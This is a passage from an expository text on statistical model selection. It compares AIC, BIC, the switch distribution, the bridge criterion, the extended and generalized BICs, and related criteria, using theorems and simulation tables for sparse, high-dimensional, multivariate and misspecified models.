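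Leeb and Pötscher measured the worst-case error of SCAD, a penalized regression method that Fan and Li had introduced in 2001. Fan and Li had tested it with eight predictors, three with strong effects and five with none, and it did better than least squares with all eight. Leeb and Pötscher repeated the test but replaced the five zero effects with small ones of varying size. At the least favorable size, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and three times with 960. When they tuned SCAD so that sparsity was no longer guaranteed, the ratio stayed at about two for all sample sizes. AIC's worst-case error is likewise bounded but not negligible.

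### One truth at a time, or all truths at once

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that BIC predicts as well as the true model in large samples, because the two take the limit differently. That efficiency result fixes the truth and lets the sample grow. The minimax standard takes the worst truth at each sample size, so the truth can change with n. Zhang and colleagues describe the minimax standard as a uniform guarantee over a set of possible truths.

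In the one-coefficient problem, suppose the predictor and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. BIC's worst case at n = 100 is a coefficient of about 0.23. With 1,000 observations, that coefficient is more than seven standard errors from zero, and BIC practically never misses it. But the worst case shifts to smaller coefficients as the sample grows, reaching 0.029 at n = 10,000 and 0.0034 at n = 1,000,000. BIC therefore eventually performs well for any fixed nonzero coefficient, but at every sample size there are some coefficients for which it performs poorly.

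Joseph Hodges gave the classic warning about relying on the first kind of limit. His estimator of a mean uses the sample average if its absolute value is larger than n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. In the limit, it does at least as well as the sample average for any fixed mean, and far better for a mean of zero. But at n = 100, its threshold is 3.2 standard errors and its worst mean squared error is 5.6 times that of the sample average. At n = 10,000, the threshold is 10 standard errors and the worst error is 69 times that of the sample average. Leeb and Pötscher quote the statistician Jaroslav Hájek on such cases: "Especially misinformative can be those limit results that are not uniform."

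A defender of BIC can correctly reply that an effect doesn't shrink as a researcher collects more data. But the researcher has one sample and doesn't know the size of the effect, so they can't use the fixed-truth theorem to tell whether the sample is large enough for the limit to be a good guide. A worst-case bound does apply to that sample, but it is too pessimistic in a field where effects are usually either absent or strong. In such a field, BIC's smaller error when the effect is zero matters more than its poor performance on weak effects, which are rare.

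### The catch-up phenomenon

Yang's theorem does not rule out methods that come close to both goals, or that reach them under a different definition of error. Van Erven and colleagues designed one to remove the delay described earlier, which they call the catch-up phenomenon, in which Bayesian methods keep favoring a smaller model until the larger one's total score catches up.

They illustrate it by predicting Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. In the first-order model, the probability of each character depends on the one before it. In the second-order model it depends on the previous two, so there are many more probabilities to estimate. The score, where lower is better, is the number of bits needed to encode the text. It is calculated by adding up −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each character that actually came next.

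The first-order model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the second-order model predicts better, but its total score catches up only at about character 310,000. Bayesian model averaging keeps predicting like the first-order model until then, so over those 210,000 characters it loses about 40,000 bits, or 0.19 bits per character, compared with switching models at about character 100,000.

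The novel is only an illustration, since nobody would seriously model English prose this way, but the same pattern is common with nested models.

### Switching between models

Van Erven and colleagues propose a remedy called the switch distribution. It puts prior probabilities on whole strategies, such as "use the first-order model for 100,000 characters, then the second-order model", instead of on single models as ordinary Bayesian averaging does. It then averages the predictions of all the strategies, weighting each by its prior probability and its performance so far. To select a single model, the analyst takes the one most likely to be in use for the next observation.

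Considering so many strategies adds surprisingly little to the score. One prior suggested in the paper gives a switch at time t the probability 1/(t(t+1)). A switch at character 100,000 then adds about 33 bits, plus a few more for the number of switches and the choice of models. In the Wilde example, switching saves about 40,000 bits. Computing time is also modest, growing in proportion to the number of models times the number of observations.

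Van Erven and colleagues proved three main things about the method:

- It is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. The prior favors strategies that switch a finite number of times and then stay with one model, which prevents endless switching.
- Its total prediction loss is never more than a constant above that of Bayesian model averaging, whatever the data.
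- For histograms with an unknown number of bins, its cumulative error attains the minimax rate, without the logarithmic factor that Bayesian averaging appears to lose.

The third result also holds for some other density and regression problems, though in regression they could verify the conditions only in special cases. It applies to averaged predictions, whereas the consistency result applies to selecting a single model. Whether a model selected by switching attains the same rate was still open, although in their experiments selection did about as well as averaging.

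Van Erven and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain how this can be compatible with Yang's theorem. They add up the error over all sample sizes from 1 to n while keeping the truth fixed, whereas Yang considers the error at n alone and lets the truth depend on n.

In the one-coefficient problem, suppose the true coefficient is 0.03. At n = 10,000 this is three standard errors, close to BIC's threshold, and BIC's error is about five times that of always estimating the coefficient. But a rule that had always left the coefficient out would have lost 0.0009 per observation, or 9 in total, while always estimating it would have lost 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or 9.8. The large error around n = 10,000 doesn't show up in the total because omitting the coefficient was harmless or even helpful in smaller samples.

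Cumulative error is the natural measure for a forecaster who makes a prediction after every observation. A scientist who analyzes one finished data set cares about the error at that sample size, and Yang's theorem still applies to that error. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* examines it for the switch distribution, with two nested models from an exponential family. The worst-case error is at most of order (log log n)/n, which is above the minimax rate by a factor of log log n, compared with log n for BIC.

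The double logarithm comes from a simplified prior that allows switches only at sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. There are about log₂ n such sizes up to n, so specifying one takes on the order of log log n bits.

The Hannan-Quinn criterion has the same worst-case rate as the switch criterion and is much simpler to use. The switch criterion's advantage is protection against optional stopping, the third of the "worlds" in the title. If the smaller model has no free parameters, the analyst can check the evidence after every observation and stop at any time, and the probability of ever finding odds of 20 to 1 or more against a true null hypothesis is still at most 5%. The Hannan-Quinn criterion gives this kind of protection only in the limit, and AIC gives none. The switch criterion's protection is much weaker when the smaller model has free parameters.

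The Bayesians whom van Erven and colleagues consulted rejected the diagnosis. They blamed the models and priors, and recommended finding better ones. Under the prior behind ordinary model averaging, the probability that another method beats averaging by 40,000 bits is at most 2^(−40,000), so someone who believed that prior would bet heavily against the catch-up phenomenon. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but argue that people often have to work with wrong ones. The Wilde example supports both sides, because its models are plainly wrong and switching still makes better use of them.

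### The bridge criterion

Other proposals keep the form of a penalized likelihood or combine existing criteria. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2015) describes a hybrid by Ching-Kang Ing that applies a BIC-like criterion to a small part of a time series and then to all of it. If the criterion selects the same model both times, that model is probably true and the analyst keeps it. Otherwise the analyst uses AIC. The parametricness index has a similar purpose.

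The bridge criterion of Ding and colleagues changes the penalty itself. It applies to autoregressions, the models discussed earlier that predict a series from its own past values. Instead of a constant charge per parameter, it has one that falls with each successive past value:

bridge criterion = deviance + 2M(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

Here k is the number of past values in the model, and M is initially the largest such number on the list. With 1,000 observations and up to ten past values, the penalty is 20 points for the first past value, 10 for the second, 6.7 for the third and 2 for the tenth. BIC's penalty is 6.9 for each, so the bridge criterion penalizes the first two more heavily than BIC does and the rest less heavily. The last past value on the list gets the same penalty as under AIC.

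The list of candidate models, whose length is M, has to grow with the sample size. If the true model uses two past values, the penalty for adding a third is 2M/3, which increases without limit as M grows, so overfitting disappears. If the process depends on infinitely many past values, the best model keeps getting larger as the sample grows, and the relevant penalties are the small ones near the end of the list. Ding and colleagues proved that the criterion is consistent in the first case and efficient in the second.

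The efficiency proof for this basic version has an awkward condition. The list must stop slightly short of the best model, and where that is depends on the unknown process. They therefore recommend a version with two steps:

1. Run AIC on a long list, though one that grows more slowly than √n.
2. Apply the bridge penalty to models no larger than AIC's choice, with a smaller M. In their experiments M was (log n)^0.9.

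If the process has infinite order, the penalties in the second step eventually fall below AIC's, so the criterion selects a model close in size to AIC's choice. If a small model is true, the early penalties are still high enough to exclude unnecessary past values in large samples.

Ding and colleagues compared the criteria on three kinds of simulated series, with 1,000 runs for each. The table gives the average prediction error, excluding the noise in new data, multiplied by 1,000.

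| True process | n | AIC | BIC | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One past value | 100 | 28.6 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| One past value | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Number of past values grows with n | 100 | 71.9 | 94.2 | 76.7 |
| Number of past values grows with n | 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Infinitely many past values | 100 | 94.7 | 122.8 | 97.8 |
| Infinitely many past values | 10,000 | 2.02 | 3.19 | 2.02 |

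The bridge criterion was never far behind the better of AIC and BIC. On real data, it predicted sea-surface temperatures in the El Niño region from 1935 to 2015 about as well as AIC and generally better than BIC. For English temperatures from 1659 to 2014, neither AIC nor BIC was always ahead, and the bridge criterion stayed close to whichever was better.

None of this conflicts with the theorem, which Yang, a coauthor of the bridge criterion, had proved ten years earlier, because consistency and efficiency are both guarantees for one fixed process. Yang also showed that the conflict extends beyond consistency. If a selection method does as well for each fixed process as an analyst who knew which of two nested models was correct, its worst-case error under the larger model does not achieve the minimax rate. A method like the bridge criterion therefore has to give up the uniform guarantee.

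Another of their simulations shows where the loss arises. The true model used two past values, and the coefficient on the second was only 0.09 in absolute value, or about two standard errors with 500 observations. At that sample size, the bridge criterion left out the second value in 56% of runs, compared with 66% for BIC and 21% for AIC. With 10,000 observations, the coefficient was nine standard errors and no criterion left the value out. The bridge criterion then selected the true model in 95% of runs, compared with 72% for AIC and 99.9% for BIC.

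The bridge criterion also gives up some of BIC's protection against overfitting. At n = 10,000, the penalty for including an unnecessary third past value is 4.9 points under the two-step version and 9.2 under BIC, and this smaller penalty explains most of the remaining 5% of errors. The analyst also has to choose M. Ding and colleagues used one formula throughout but say that tuning it to a particular data set may give much better predictions. Their theory requires a list in a fixed order, and they leave other kinds of models to future work. In a regression where predictors can enter in any combination, the predictors have no natural order, so it is unclear where the declining penalties should start.

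## When there are very many candidate predictors

The theorems behind BIC's consistency assume that the list of candidate predictors stays fixed as the sample grows. In genomics and many other fields, the list grows too, and there can be more candidates than observations. Suppose there are 10,000 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, all independent of one another and unrelated to the outcome. AIC includes each with a probability of 15.7%, so it selects about 157 of them on average. BIC selects about 2.4 on average, and excludes all 1,000 in only 9% of samples.

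### Why BIC's threshold is too low

Adding one needless predictor lowers the deviance by 1 on average, but the largest drop among 1,000 of them is typically about 11.5, which is above BIC's threshold of 9.2. With p independent needless predictors, the largest drop grows roughly like 2 log p. BIC's threshold depends only on n, so it does not rise when the analyst adds candidates.

Wang, Li and Leng (2008), in *Shrinkage Tuning Parameter Selection with a Diverging Number of Parameters*, explain why the usual proof that BIC is consistent fails when the list of candidate predictors grows with the sample. The proof shows that the true model has a better BIC than any one overfitted model, with probability tending to one. If the list is fixed, so is the number of overfitted models, and the true model eventually beats all of them at once. If the list grows, the number of overfitted models grows extremely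 fast, and the true model may be very likely to beat each one but still likely to lose to at least one of them.

BIC can still exclude needless predictors if their number grows slowly enough with the sample size. Given n observations and p independent needless predictors, it admits roughly 0.8p/√(n log n) of them on average. This number tends to zero if p grows no faster than √n, but rises if p grows as fast as n. With 10,000 observations and 10,000 needless predictors, BIC admits about 24.

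### The risk inflation criterion

Foster and George (1994), in *The Risk Inflation Criterion for Multiple Regression*, judged selection methods by their risk inflation. This is essentially the largest increase in expected error that can result from having to select the predictors instead of knowing the correct ones. Their criterion is

RIC = deviance + 2k log p

With 1,000 candidates, RIC's threshold is 13.8, or 3.7 standard errors. If none of the candidates is real, RIC admits an average of 0.20 predictors per sample and admits none in 82% of samples. If one is real and its effect has the least favorable size for the criterion in use, the prediction error is about 573 times as large under AIC, 32 times under BIC and 11 times under RIC as it would be for an analyst who knew which predictor was real. Foster and George found RIC close to optimal by this standard when the predictors are uncorrelated.

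RIC is stricter than BIC when p is larger than √n, which here means more than 100 candidates. But its penalty does not depend on n, so for a fixed list of candidates it is inconsistent for the same reason as AIC. With 1,000 candidates, it admits 0.20 needless predictors on average, however large the sample. With a million candidates, the average falls only to 0.15.

### The extended BIC and its prior

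Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, reexamined the Bayesian argument behind BIC. Ordinary BIC treats every model as equally probable before the data arrive. With 1,000 candidate predictors, there are 1,000 models with one predictor, 499,500 with two, and about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ with 500. Treating them all as equally probable therefore means being nearly certain in advance that between 400 and 600 of the predictors are real, an assumption few geneticists would accept.

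Chen and Chen's criterion adds a term for the number of models of each size:

extended BIC = deviance + k log n + 2γ log N(j)

Here N(j) is the number of candidate models with j predictors, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The extra term corresponds to giving each model a prior probability proportional to 1/N(j)^γ. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary BIC. With γ = 1, all model sizes are equally probable, and models of the same size split that size's probability equally. Each one-predictor model then gets a thousandth of the probability for its size, and each 500-predictor model gets almost none.

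This prior favors a small model over any single larger model with up to half of the predictors, but it does not assume that few predictors are real. With γ = 1 and 1,000 candidates, it makes 900 real predictors as probable as nine. Finding ten real predictors therefore makes an eleventh more plausible, and the extra penalty falls as the model grows. It is 13.8 points for the first predictor, 9.0 for the eleventh and 4.4 for the 101st, in addition to the usual log n for each.

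Chen and Chen proved that the criterion is consistent when the number of real predictors is fixed and p grows like n^κ, provided that

γ > 1 − 1/(2κ)

The condition can be derived with a rough calculation. Adding one predictor to a small model raises the penalty by about log n + 2γ log p. To exclude needless predictors, this increase must exceed the largest drop in deviance that chance produces, about 2 log p. Substituting κ log n for log p and solving for γ gives the condition. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations, κ is 0.75, so γ must exceed one third. With as many candidates as observations, γ must exceed one half. If κ is below one half, γ = 0 is enough, which agrees with the √n limit for ordinary BIC.

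### When the true model grows too

In large genetic studies, the real predictors may be few compared with the candidates but still numerous, with effects that taper off toward zero. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, therefore let the number of real predictors grow like n^c. Their theorem has two main requirements:

- The smallest real effect, in standard errors, must grow faster than √(s log p), where s is the number of real predictors.
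- If p grows like n^κ, γ must exceed (κ + c − 0.5)/(κ − c).

The second requirement becomes harder to meet as the true model grows, because the penalty for each further predictor shrinks and a larger γ is needed to offset this. If p grows as fast as n, γ must be above 0.875 when c = 0.2, and above 1 for any c above 0.25, which is outside the range that Chen and Chen proposed.

Wang and colleagues modified BIC more simply:

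modified BIC = deviance + Cₙ k log n

The factor Cₙ must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as the analyst likes. They used log log p, which is 1.93 for 1,000 candidates but below 1 for fewer than 16, where the criterion becomes more lenient than BIC. They proved that the modified criterion is consistent whether the size of the true model is fixed or growing, provided that the list of candidates grows more slowly than n and the smallest real effect, in standard errors, grows faster than √(Cₙ p log n). In the example with 1,000 candidates, that square root is 133, so the theorem gives reassurance only about effects so large that hardly any criterion would miss them.

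In one of their simulations, the number of candidate predictors grew like n^(1/4), and a third of the candidates were real. The modified BIC approached perfect recovery as the sample grew, while generalized cross-validation, which behaves like AIC, kept overfitting. But n^(1/4) is well within the √n limit, so the simulation does not show that the factor Cₙ was needed.

The next table compares the criteria for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 observations. The last column assumes that a single predictor is real, with an effect of 4 standard errors. The figures for the extended BIC are approximate because its penalty depends on the size of the model.

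| Criterion | Penalty for the first predictor | Threshold in standard errors | Needless predictors admitted | Finds an effect of size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | 1.41 | 157 | 99.5% |
| BIC | 9.2 | 3.03 | 2.4 | 83% |
| RIC | 13.8 | 3.72 | 0.20 | 61% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 16.1 | 4.01 | 0.06 | 49% |
| Modified BIC | 17.8 | 4.22 | 0.02 | 41% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 23.0 | 4.80 | 0.002 | 21% |

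### When many of the candidates are real

The stricter criteria work well only if the truth is sparse, meaning that a small fraction of the candidates have real effects. Suppose now that each real effect is 3 standard errors in size. The table gives the average number of mistakes (needless predictors included plus real ones missed) and the prediction error in the same units as before.

| Real effects among 1,000 | Mistakes: AIC | BIC | RIC | Prediction error: AIC | BIC | RIC |
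|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 579 | 78 | 76 |
| 100 | 147 | 54 | 77 | 642 | 537 | 736 |
| 300 | 127 | 156 | 229 | 782 | 1,556 | 2,201 |

BIC makes fewer mistakes than RIC once nine predictors have real effects, and AIC makes fewer than BIC once about 253 do. With 300 real effects, keeping all 1,000 predictors would give a prediction error of 1,000, well below that of either BIC or RIC.

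According to Butucea and colleagues' formula for the best threshold, RIC's threshold is right for effects of this size if about 3 of the 1,000 predictors are real, and BIC's is right if about 20 are. An analyst who has no idea what proportion of the predictors are real can try to estimate it from the data. Dutta and colleagues describe one such method, George and Foster's parametric empirical Bayes selection, and credit it with handling both the complexity of the models and the number of comparisons.

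Chen and Chen reported that in their simulations the extended BIC missed only a few more real predictors than BIC and tightly limited false ones. Luo and Chen's simulations show that it can miss many more real predictors than BIC. They let the number of candidates grow almost exponentially with a power of the sample size, and set the correlation between neighbouring predictors at 0.5. A screening step first discarded most candidates. Each criterion then chose among models fitted by SCAD, the penalized regression method described earlier. The table gives averages over 200 datasets for the weakest signal they tried, with γ = 1 for the extended BIC.

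| n | Candidates | Real | BIC finds | Needless share of BIC's choices | Extended BIC finds | Needless share of its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 8 | 53% | 51% | 20% | 4% |
| 200 | 595 | 12 | 61% | 62% | 26% | 1% |
| 500 | 6,655 | 16 | 73% | 77% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 74,622 | 18 | 76% | 83% | 49% | 0.5% |

BIC's selections became less reliable as the sample grew, because the number of candidates grew faster than its penalty could offset. Nearly all the predictors selected by the extended BIC were real, but it missed half of the real ones even with 1,000 observations. When Luo and Chen halved the number of real predictors to nine and used the strongest signal they tested, both criteria found all nine with 1,000 observations. However, 47% of the predictors BIC selected were irrelevant, compared with 0.2% for the extended BIC.

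### Recent comparisons

Sardy, van Cutsem and van de Geer (2026), in *The Pivotal Information Criterion*, argue that the penalties of both AIC and BIC are too small when there are many predictors. They use the smallest penalty that gives the criterion a 95% probability of selecting no predictors when none is needed. With 100 weakly correlated predictors, none enters the model unless the strongest is at least about 3.5 standard errors from zero. They call this level the detection boundary, after earlier work which found that sufficiently weak effects cannot be distinguished from noise when there are many coefficients.

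They tested their criterion on regressions with 100 independent predictors, of which between 0 and 25 had strong effects, using 75 or 150 observations. It recovered the true model almost every time up to a certain number of real predictors, and almost never beyond that number, which was larger with 150 observations. On average, no more than 5% of the predictors it selected were unnecessary, so it failed on complex true models by missing real predictors, even though each had a strong effect.

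In these tests, the extended BIC consistently did better than BIC but worse than the new criterion. The comparison used γ = 0.5, which is borderline under Chen and Chen's condition that γ should exceed 0.46 for 150 observations and 0.53 for 75. A larger γ might have narrowed the gap between the extended BIC and the new criterion. In another test, where the response was a count, the extended BIC did about as well as the new criterion.

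BIC kept superfluous terms in the equations of motion discussed earlier. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* presents the extended BIC as one way to account for the size of the library of candidate terms.

With many candidates, analysts also have to search for the best score. Every added predictor doubles the number of models, so 1,000 predictors give about 10³⁰¹. Vanhoefer, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable branch-and-bound model selection with non-monotonic criteria*, found a way to skip many models and still guarantee finding the best one. A model never fits better than a larger one that contains it, so the larger model's deviance plus the smaller model's penalty gives the lowest score the smaller model could have. If that is worse than the best score found so far, the computer can skip the smaller model. In a problem with 2³² models, about 4 billion, this was more than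 6,000 times as fast as fitting them all. The method is still far too slow for 1,000 predictors, so analysts use approximate searches.

A common shortcut is the LASSO, a regression method that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, producing a short sequence of models to compare. In the simulations of *What is in the model?*, choosing from this sequence by BIC worked about as well as a full search when there were six predictors. With 50 highly correlated predictors, this method needed much larger samples than a genetic search. Choosing by cross-validation, which selects for predictive accuracy, recovered the true model in at most 23% of datasets, even with six predictors. About 30% of the predictors it selected were unnecessary, however large the sample.

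*Smooth Information Criterion for Variable Selection in Generalised Linear Models* (2026) compared five methods, including SCAD, the LASSO and stepwise selection by BIC. The methods differed far more in how often they recovered exactly the right predictors than in how well they predicted. Methods that predict about equally well could therefore lead a scientist to quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

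These theorems and simulations assume that the errors follow the distribution the models specify. Jinchi Lv and Jun Liu dropped this assumption when they derived penalties for misspecified models.

### When there are many responses

The usual ranking of AIC and BIC can reverse when researchers measure many responses on each subject, such as the concentrations of dozens of chemicals in each sample. In the standard model, a predictor either enters the equations for all the responses or for none. With r responses, each included predictor adds r coefficients, which increases the AIC penalty by 2r and the BIC penalty by r log n.

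Yanagihara, Wakaki and Fujikoshi (2015), in *A consistency property of the AIC for multivariate linear models*, showed that AIC can be consistent and BIC inconsistent when the number of responses r grows with the sample size n so that r/n tends to a constant below 1.

AIC improves with more responses because chance gains in fit become more predictable, as they did earlier when needless parameters entered in large groups. If the number of responses, r, is small compared with n, adding a needless predictor lowers the deviance by about r on average, with a standard deviation of √(2r), while AIC's penalty increases by 2r. With 30 responses, the chance that AIC admits the predictor is about 0.1%.

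When r is a sizable fraction of n, the average gain is larger, because the analyst also has to estimate how the errors in the different responses vary together. Per coefficient, it tends to

−log(1 − c)/c

This threshold is 1.19 at c = 0.3 and 1.39 at c = 0.5, and it reaches AIC's penalty of 2 at c = 0.797, so AIC is consistent below that ratio and inconsistent above it. AICc, whose penalty rises with the number of responses, is consistent at every ratio below 1.

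BIC's penalty easily excludes needless predictors, but it can exclude real ones too. BIC is consistent if each real predictor affects the responses in its own pattern, which no combination of the others reproduces. If the real predictors all share one pattern, their combined effect shows up in only one combination of the responses, so leaving out several of them raises the deviance by an amount that grows only like n log r. Leaving out four saves 4r log n in penalty, or 4cn log n where c = r/n. If c exceeds one quarter, this saving is eventually larger than the rise in deviance.

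Their simulation used this case, which is unfavorable for BIC. Five real predictors each affected all the responses equally. The ten candidate models added predictors in a fixed order, from the first alone to all ten. The table shows how often each criterion chose the true model in 10,000 runs.

| n | Responses | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 75.8% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 79.1% | 79.9% | 99.9% |
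| 100 | 10 | 92.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 97.0% | 40.1% | 0% |
| 200 | 30 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 60 | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With two response variables, the criteria behaved as classical theory predicts. When the number of responses was 30% of the sample size, BIC never found the true model. At n = 100, its penalty for adding the four real predictors after the first was 553 points, compared with 240 under AIC. AICc also penalized predictors too heavily at that sample size, but did better with larger samples. At n = 1,000 with 300 responses, increasing the number of candidate predictors to 156 did not change the results for AIC or BIC.

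The theory assumes that the true model is among the candidates, that it has a fixed number of predictors, and that their total effect grows in proportion to both the sample size and the number of responses. A predictor that influenced only one of 300 responses would not meet the last condition, and including it would raise the AIC penalty by 600 points.

Similar reversals occur in other problems where a single choice adds many parameters. Fujikoshi mentions one in estimating the dimensionality of a multivariate regression. *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) finds that AIC is inconsistent and BIC consistent when the number of measured variables is fixed, but that their behavior changes when that number grows with the sample size. *Statistical inference for extremal directions in high-dimensional spaces* (2026), which is about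 estimating the number of directions in which extreme events tend to occur, also gives conditions under which AIC becomes consistent.

Yanagihara and colleagues conclude that analysts should select predictors using all the responses together, not one response at a time. That is good advice when the same predictors drive all the responses. If different predictors drive different responses, a joint model has to include all of them in every equation, and most of the added coefficients are unnecessary.

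## When counting parameters mismeasures complexity

The number of parameters, k, is the right measure of complexity for AIC and BIC only if the model describes the randomness in the data correctly and its likelihood has one well-defined peak. When either assumption fails, the right penalty for a parameter can be several times the AIC penalty, or only a fraction of it.

### The best wrong model

Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, define the best version of a wrong model as the one closest in KL divergence to the distribution that generated the data. They study generalized linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. Each of these models has exactly one closest set of parameter values, and the maximum-likelihood estimates approach it as the sample grows. But the estimates may vary around those values by more or less than the model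 implies.

Suppose an analyst estimates an unknown mean μ from n observations, assuming their variance is 1 when it is really 4. AIC's penalty for this parameter is 2, which is twice the average of n(x̄ − μ)² when the variance is 1. When the variance is 4, that average is 4, so the penalty should be 8.

With several parameters, the comparison requires two matrices. The estimates in a regression depend on the data through certain sums, one per predictor, of the predictor times the response. Let A be the covariance matrix that these sums would have if the best wrong model were true, and B their actual covariance matrix. Lv and Liu compare the two through

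H = A⁻¹B

If the model is correct, A equals B and H is the identity matrix. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is then k. In general the trace takes the place of k in Akaike's argument, which gives the generalized AIC:

GAIC = deviance + 2 tr(H)

Takeuchi had found this correction in 1976 for observations that all follow the same distribution. Lv and Liu proved it for regressions, where the distribution changes with the predictors.

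### A generalized BIC

Lv and Liu also expanded the marginal likelihood of a wrong model, which led to two more criteria:

GBIC = deviance + k log n − log det(H)

GBICp = deviance + k log n + tr(H) − log det(H)

GBICp gives each model a prior probability that falls as the expected loss from estimating its parameters rises. In a correct model, this prior adds 1 point per parameter to BIC's penalty. One can rewrite the formula as

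GBICp = deviance + k(1 + log n) + [tr(H) − log det(H) − k]

The middle term penalizes dimension. The term in brackets penalizes misspecification: it is zero when A equals B and positive otherwise.

The table gives the penalty for the unknown mean at n = 100, when the analyst assumes a variance of 1.

| Actual variance | AIC | GAIC | BIC | GBIC | GBICp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
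| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

GBIC, unlike GAIC, becomes more lenient when the data are noisier than the model assumes. This happens because Lv and Liu measure the parameters on a scale set by the actual variability, so noisier data imply a narrower prior. GBICp reverses the effect when the variance is 4.

### Simulations with the wrong variance

In one simulation, the true curve was a cubic polynomial in x, and the variance of the noise was proportional to the absolute value of x. The candidates were polynomials of degree 1 to 6 that all assumed a constant variance. The estimated coefficients of high powers of x depend mostly on observations far from zero, where the noise was greatest. In large samples, a needless x⁴ term would lower the deviance by 3.4 on average instead of 1, so the right penalty for it is about 6.8.

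The table shows how many times in 100 runs each criterion chose the cubic, at the lower of two noise levels.

| Criterion | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48 | 47 | 54 |
| BIC | 62 | 63 | 81 |
| GAIC | 78 | 88 | 97 |
| GBIC | 97 | 92 | 91 |
| GBICp | 94 | 98 | 99 |

At n = 80, AIC overfitted in 46% of runs and BIC in 19%. The earlier calculation for three unnecessary terms in a fixed order, with constant variance, gives 24% for AIC and about 4% for BIC.

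The formulas explain only part of the improvement. In large samples, GBIC's penalty for the x⁴ term would be about a point lower than BIC's, yet GBIC overfitted less. The rest probably comes from how Lv and Liu estimated H. A comes from the fitted model, but B depends on the actual variability, which is unknown. For the determinant, they used each squared residual to estimate that observation's variance. For the trace, they resampled errors estimated from a larger model using cross-validation.

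In small samples, these estimates can raise the penalty for unnecessary parameters even when the model is correctly specified. When Lv and Liu simulated a correct model with 20 observations, GAIC selected it in 79 of 100 runs and AIC in 55. GAIC's advantage is therefore partly a small-sample correction, similar in effect to AICc.

The heavier penalty can also cause underfitting. With 20 observations and twice as much noise, GAIC chose a polynomial of too low a degree in a quarter of the runs.

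### Missing terms and many candidates

A model can also be wrong because it omits a term. Lv and Liu simulated a response that depended on five predictors and on the product of two of them, but none of their candidate models included products. With 80 observations and 200 possible predictors, AIC and BIC never selected exactly those five predictors. GBIC did so in 3% of runs, GAIC in 27% and GBICp in 43%.

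They then added five more real predictors with weaker effects. AIC and BIC each included all ten in 78% of runs, but always with needless ones as well. The stricter criteria, GAIC and GBICp, included all ten in 25% and 27% of runs. Their median prediction errors were still lower, at 1.81 and 1.70 compared with about 2.05 for AIC and BIC, because AIC and BIC typically selected about 12 needless predictors.

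*Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, by Basu, Feng and Lv, extends the approach to lists longer than the sample. Like the extended BIC, it divides the prior probability for each model size among all the models of that size. For models much smaller than the list of candidates, this gives

GBICp = deviance + 2k log max(n, p) + tr(H) − log det(H)

where p is the number of candidate predictors. With 100 observations and 3,200 candidates, each parameter costs 16.1 points before the terms for misspecification, compared with 4.6 under BIC.

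In one test, the response depended on five predictors through curves, while the candidates were all linear.

| Candidates | AIC | BIC | GAIC | Original GBICp | New GBICp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 51% | 65% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 77% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which each criterion selected exactly the right five. Every criterion included all five in every run, so every failure was due to overfitting.

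A second test compared wrong and correct candidates directly, using the regressions described earlier with five strong effects and five very weak ones. The true model again included a product of two predictors. With 3,200 candidates, BIC selected exactly the strong predictors in 84% of runs when the analyst included the product and in none when it was left out. The new GBICp did so in 95% of runs with the product and 64% without it.

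The simulations did not include the extended BIC, so they do not separate the benefit of correcting for misspecification from the benefit of correcting for the number of candidates. The large gap between the old and new versions of GBICp suggests that correcting for the number of candidates helped more.

Basu, Feng and Lv also proved that simple estimates of the trace and determinant of H approach the right values even when the model is wrong. The proof requires the model's systematic errors to become small for most observations as the sample grows. A model that always omits a relevant product of two predictors does not meet this requirement, although the method worked fairly well in that case.

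### Findley's counterexamples

In Findley's two counterexamples, mentioned earlier, the larger of two wrong models predicts better, but the probability that BIC chooses the smaller one approaches 1 as the sample grows.

In the first, a series has noise with a variance of 1 and a mean that fades over time:

mean at time t = a / (2√t)

One candidate fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates a constant mean, so both are wrong. The series average shrinks toward zero like *a*/√n, at the same rate as its standard error. The estimated constant therefore stays about *a* standard errors from zero, however long the series is.

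Findley measured how well each model predicts an independent copy of the whole series. Estimating the constant reduces the total squared error by a² − 1, so it improves prediction whenever a exceeds 1. For a = 2, AIC selects the constant in 72% of long series. BIC selects it in about 44% of series at n = 100, 15% at n = 10,000 and 4% at n = 1,000,000.

Which model is better in this example depends on what the analyst wants to predict. By the end of the series, the mean has fallen to half its average over the whole period, so zero and the estimated constant are equally far from it on average. The constant also has estimation error, so the smaller model, which predicts zero, is slightly better for forecasting the next value.

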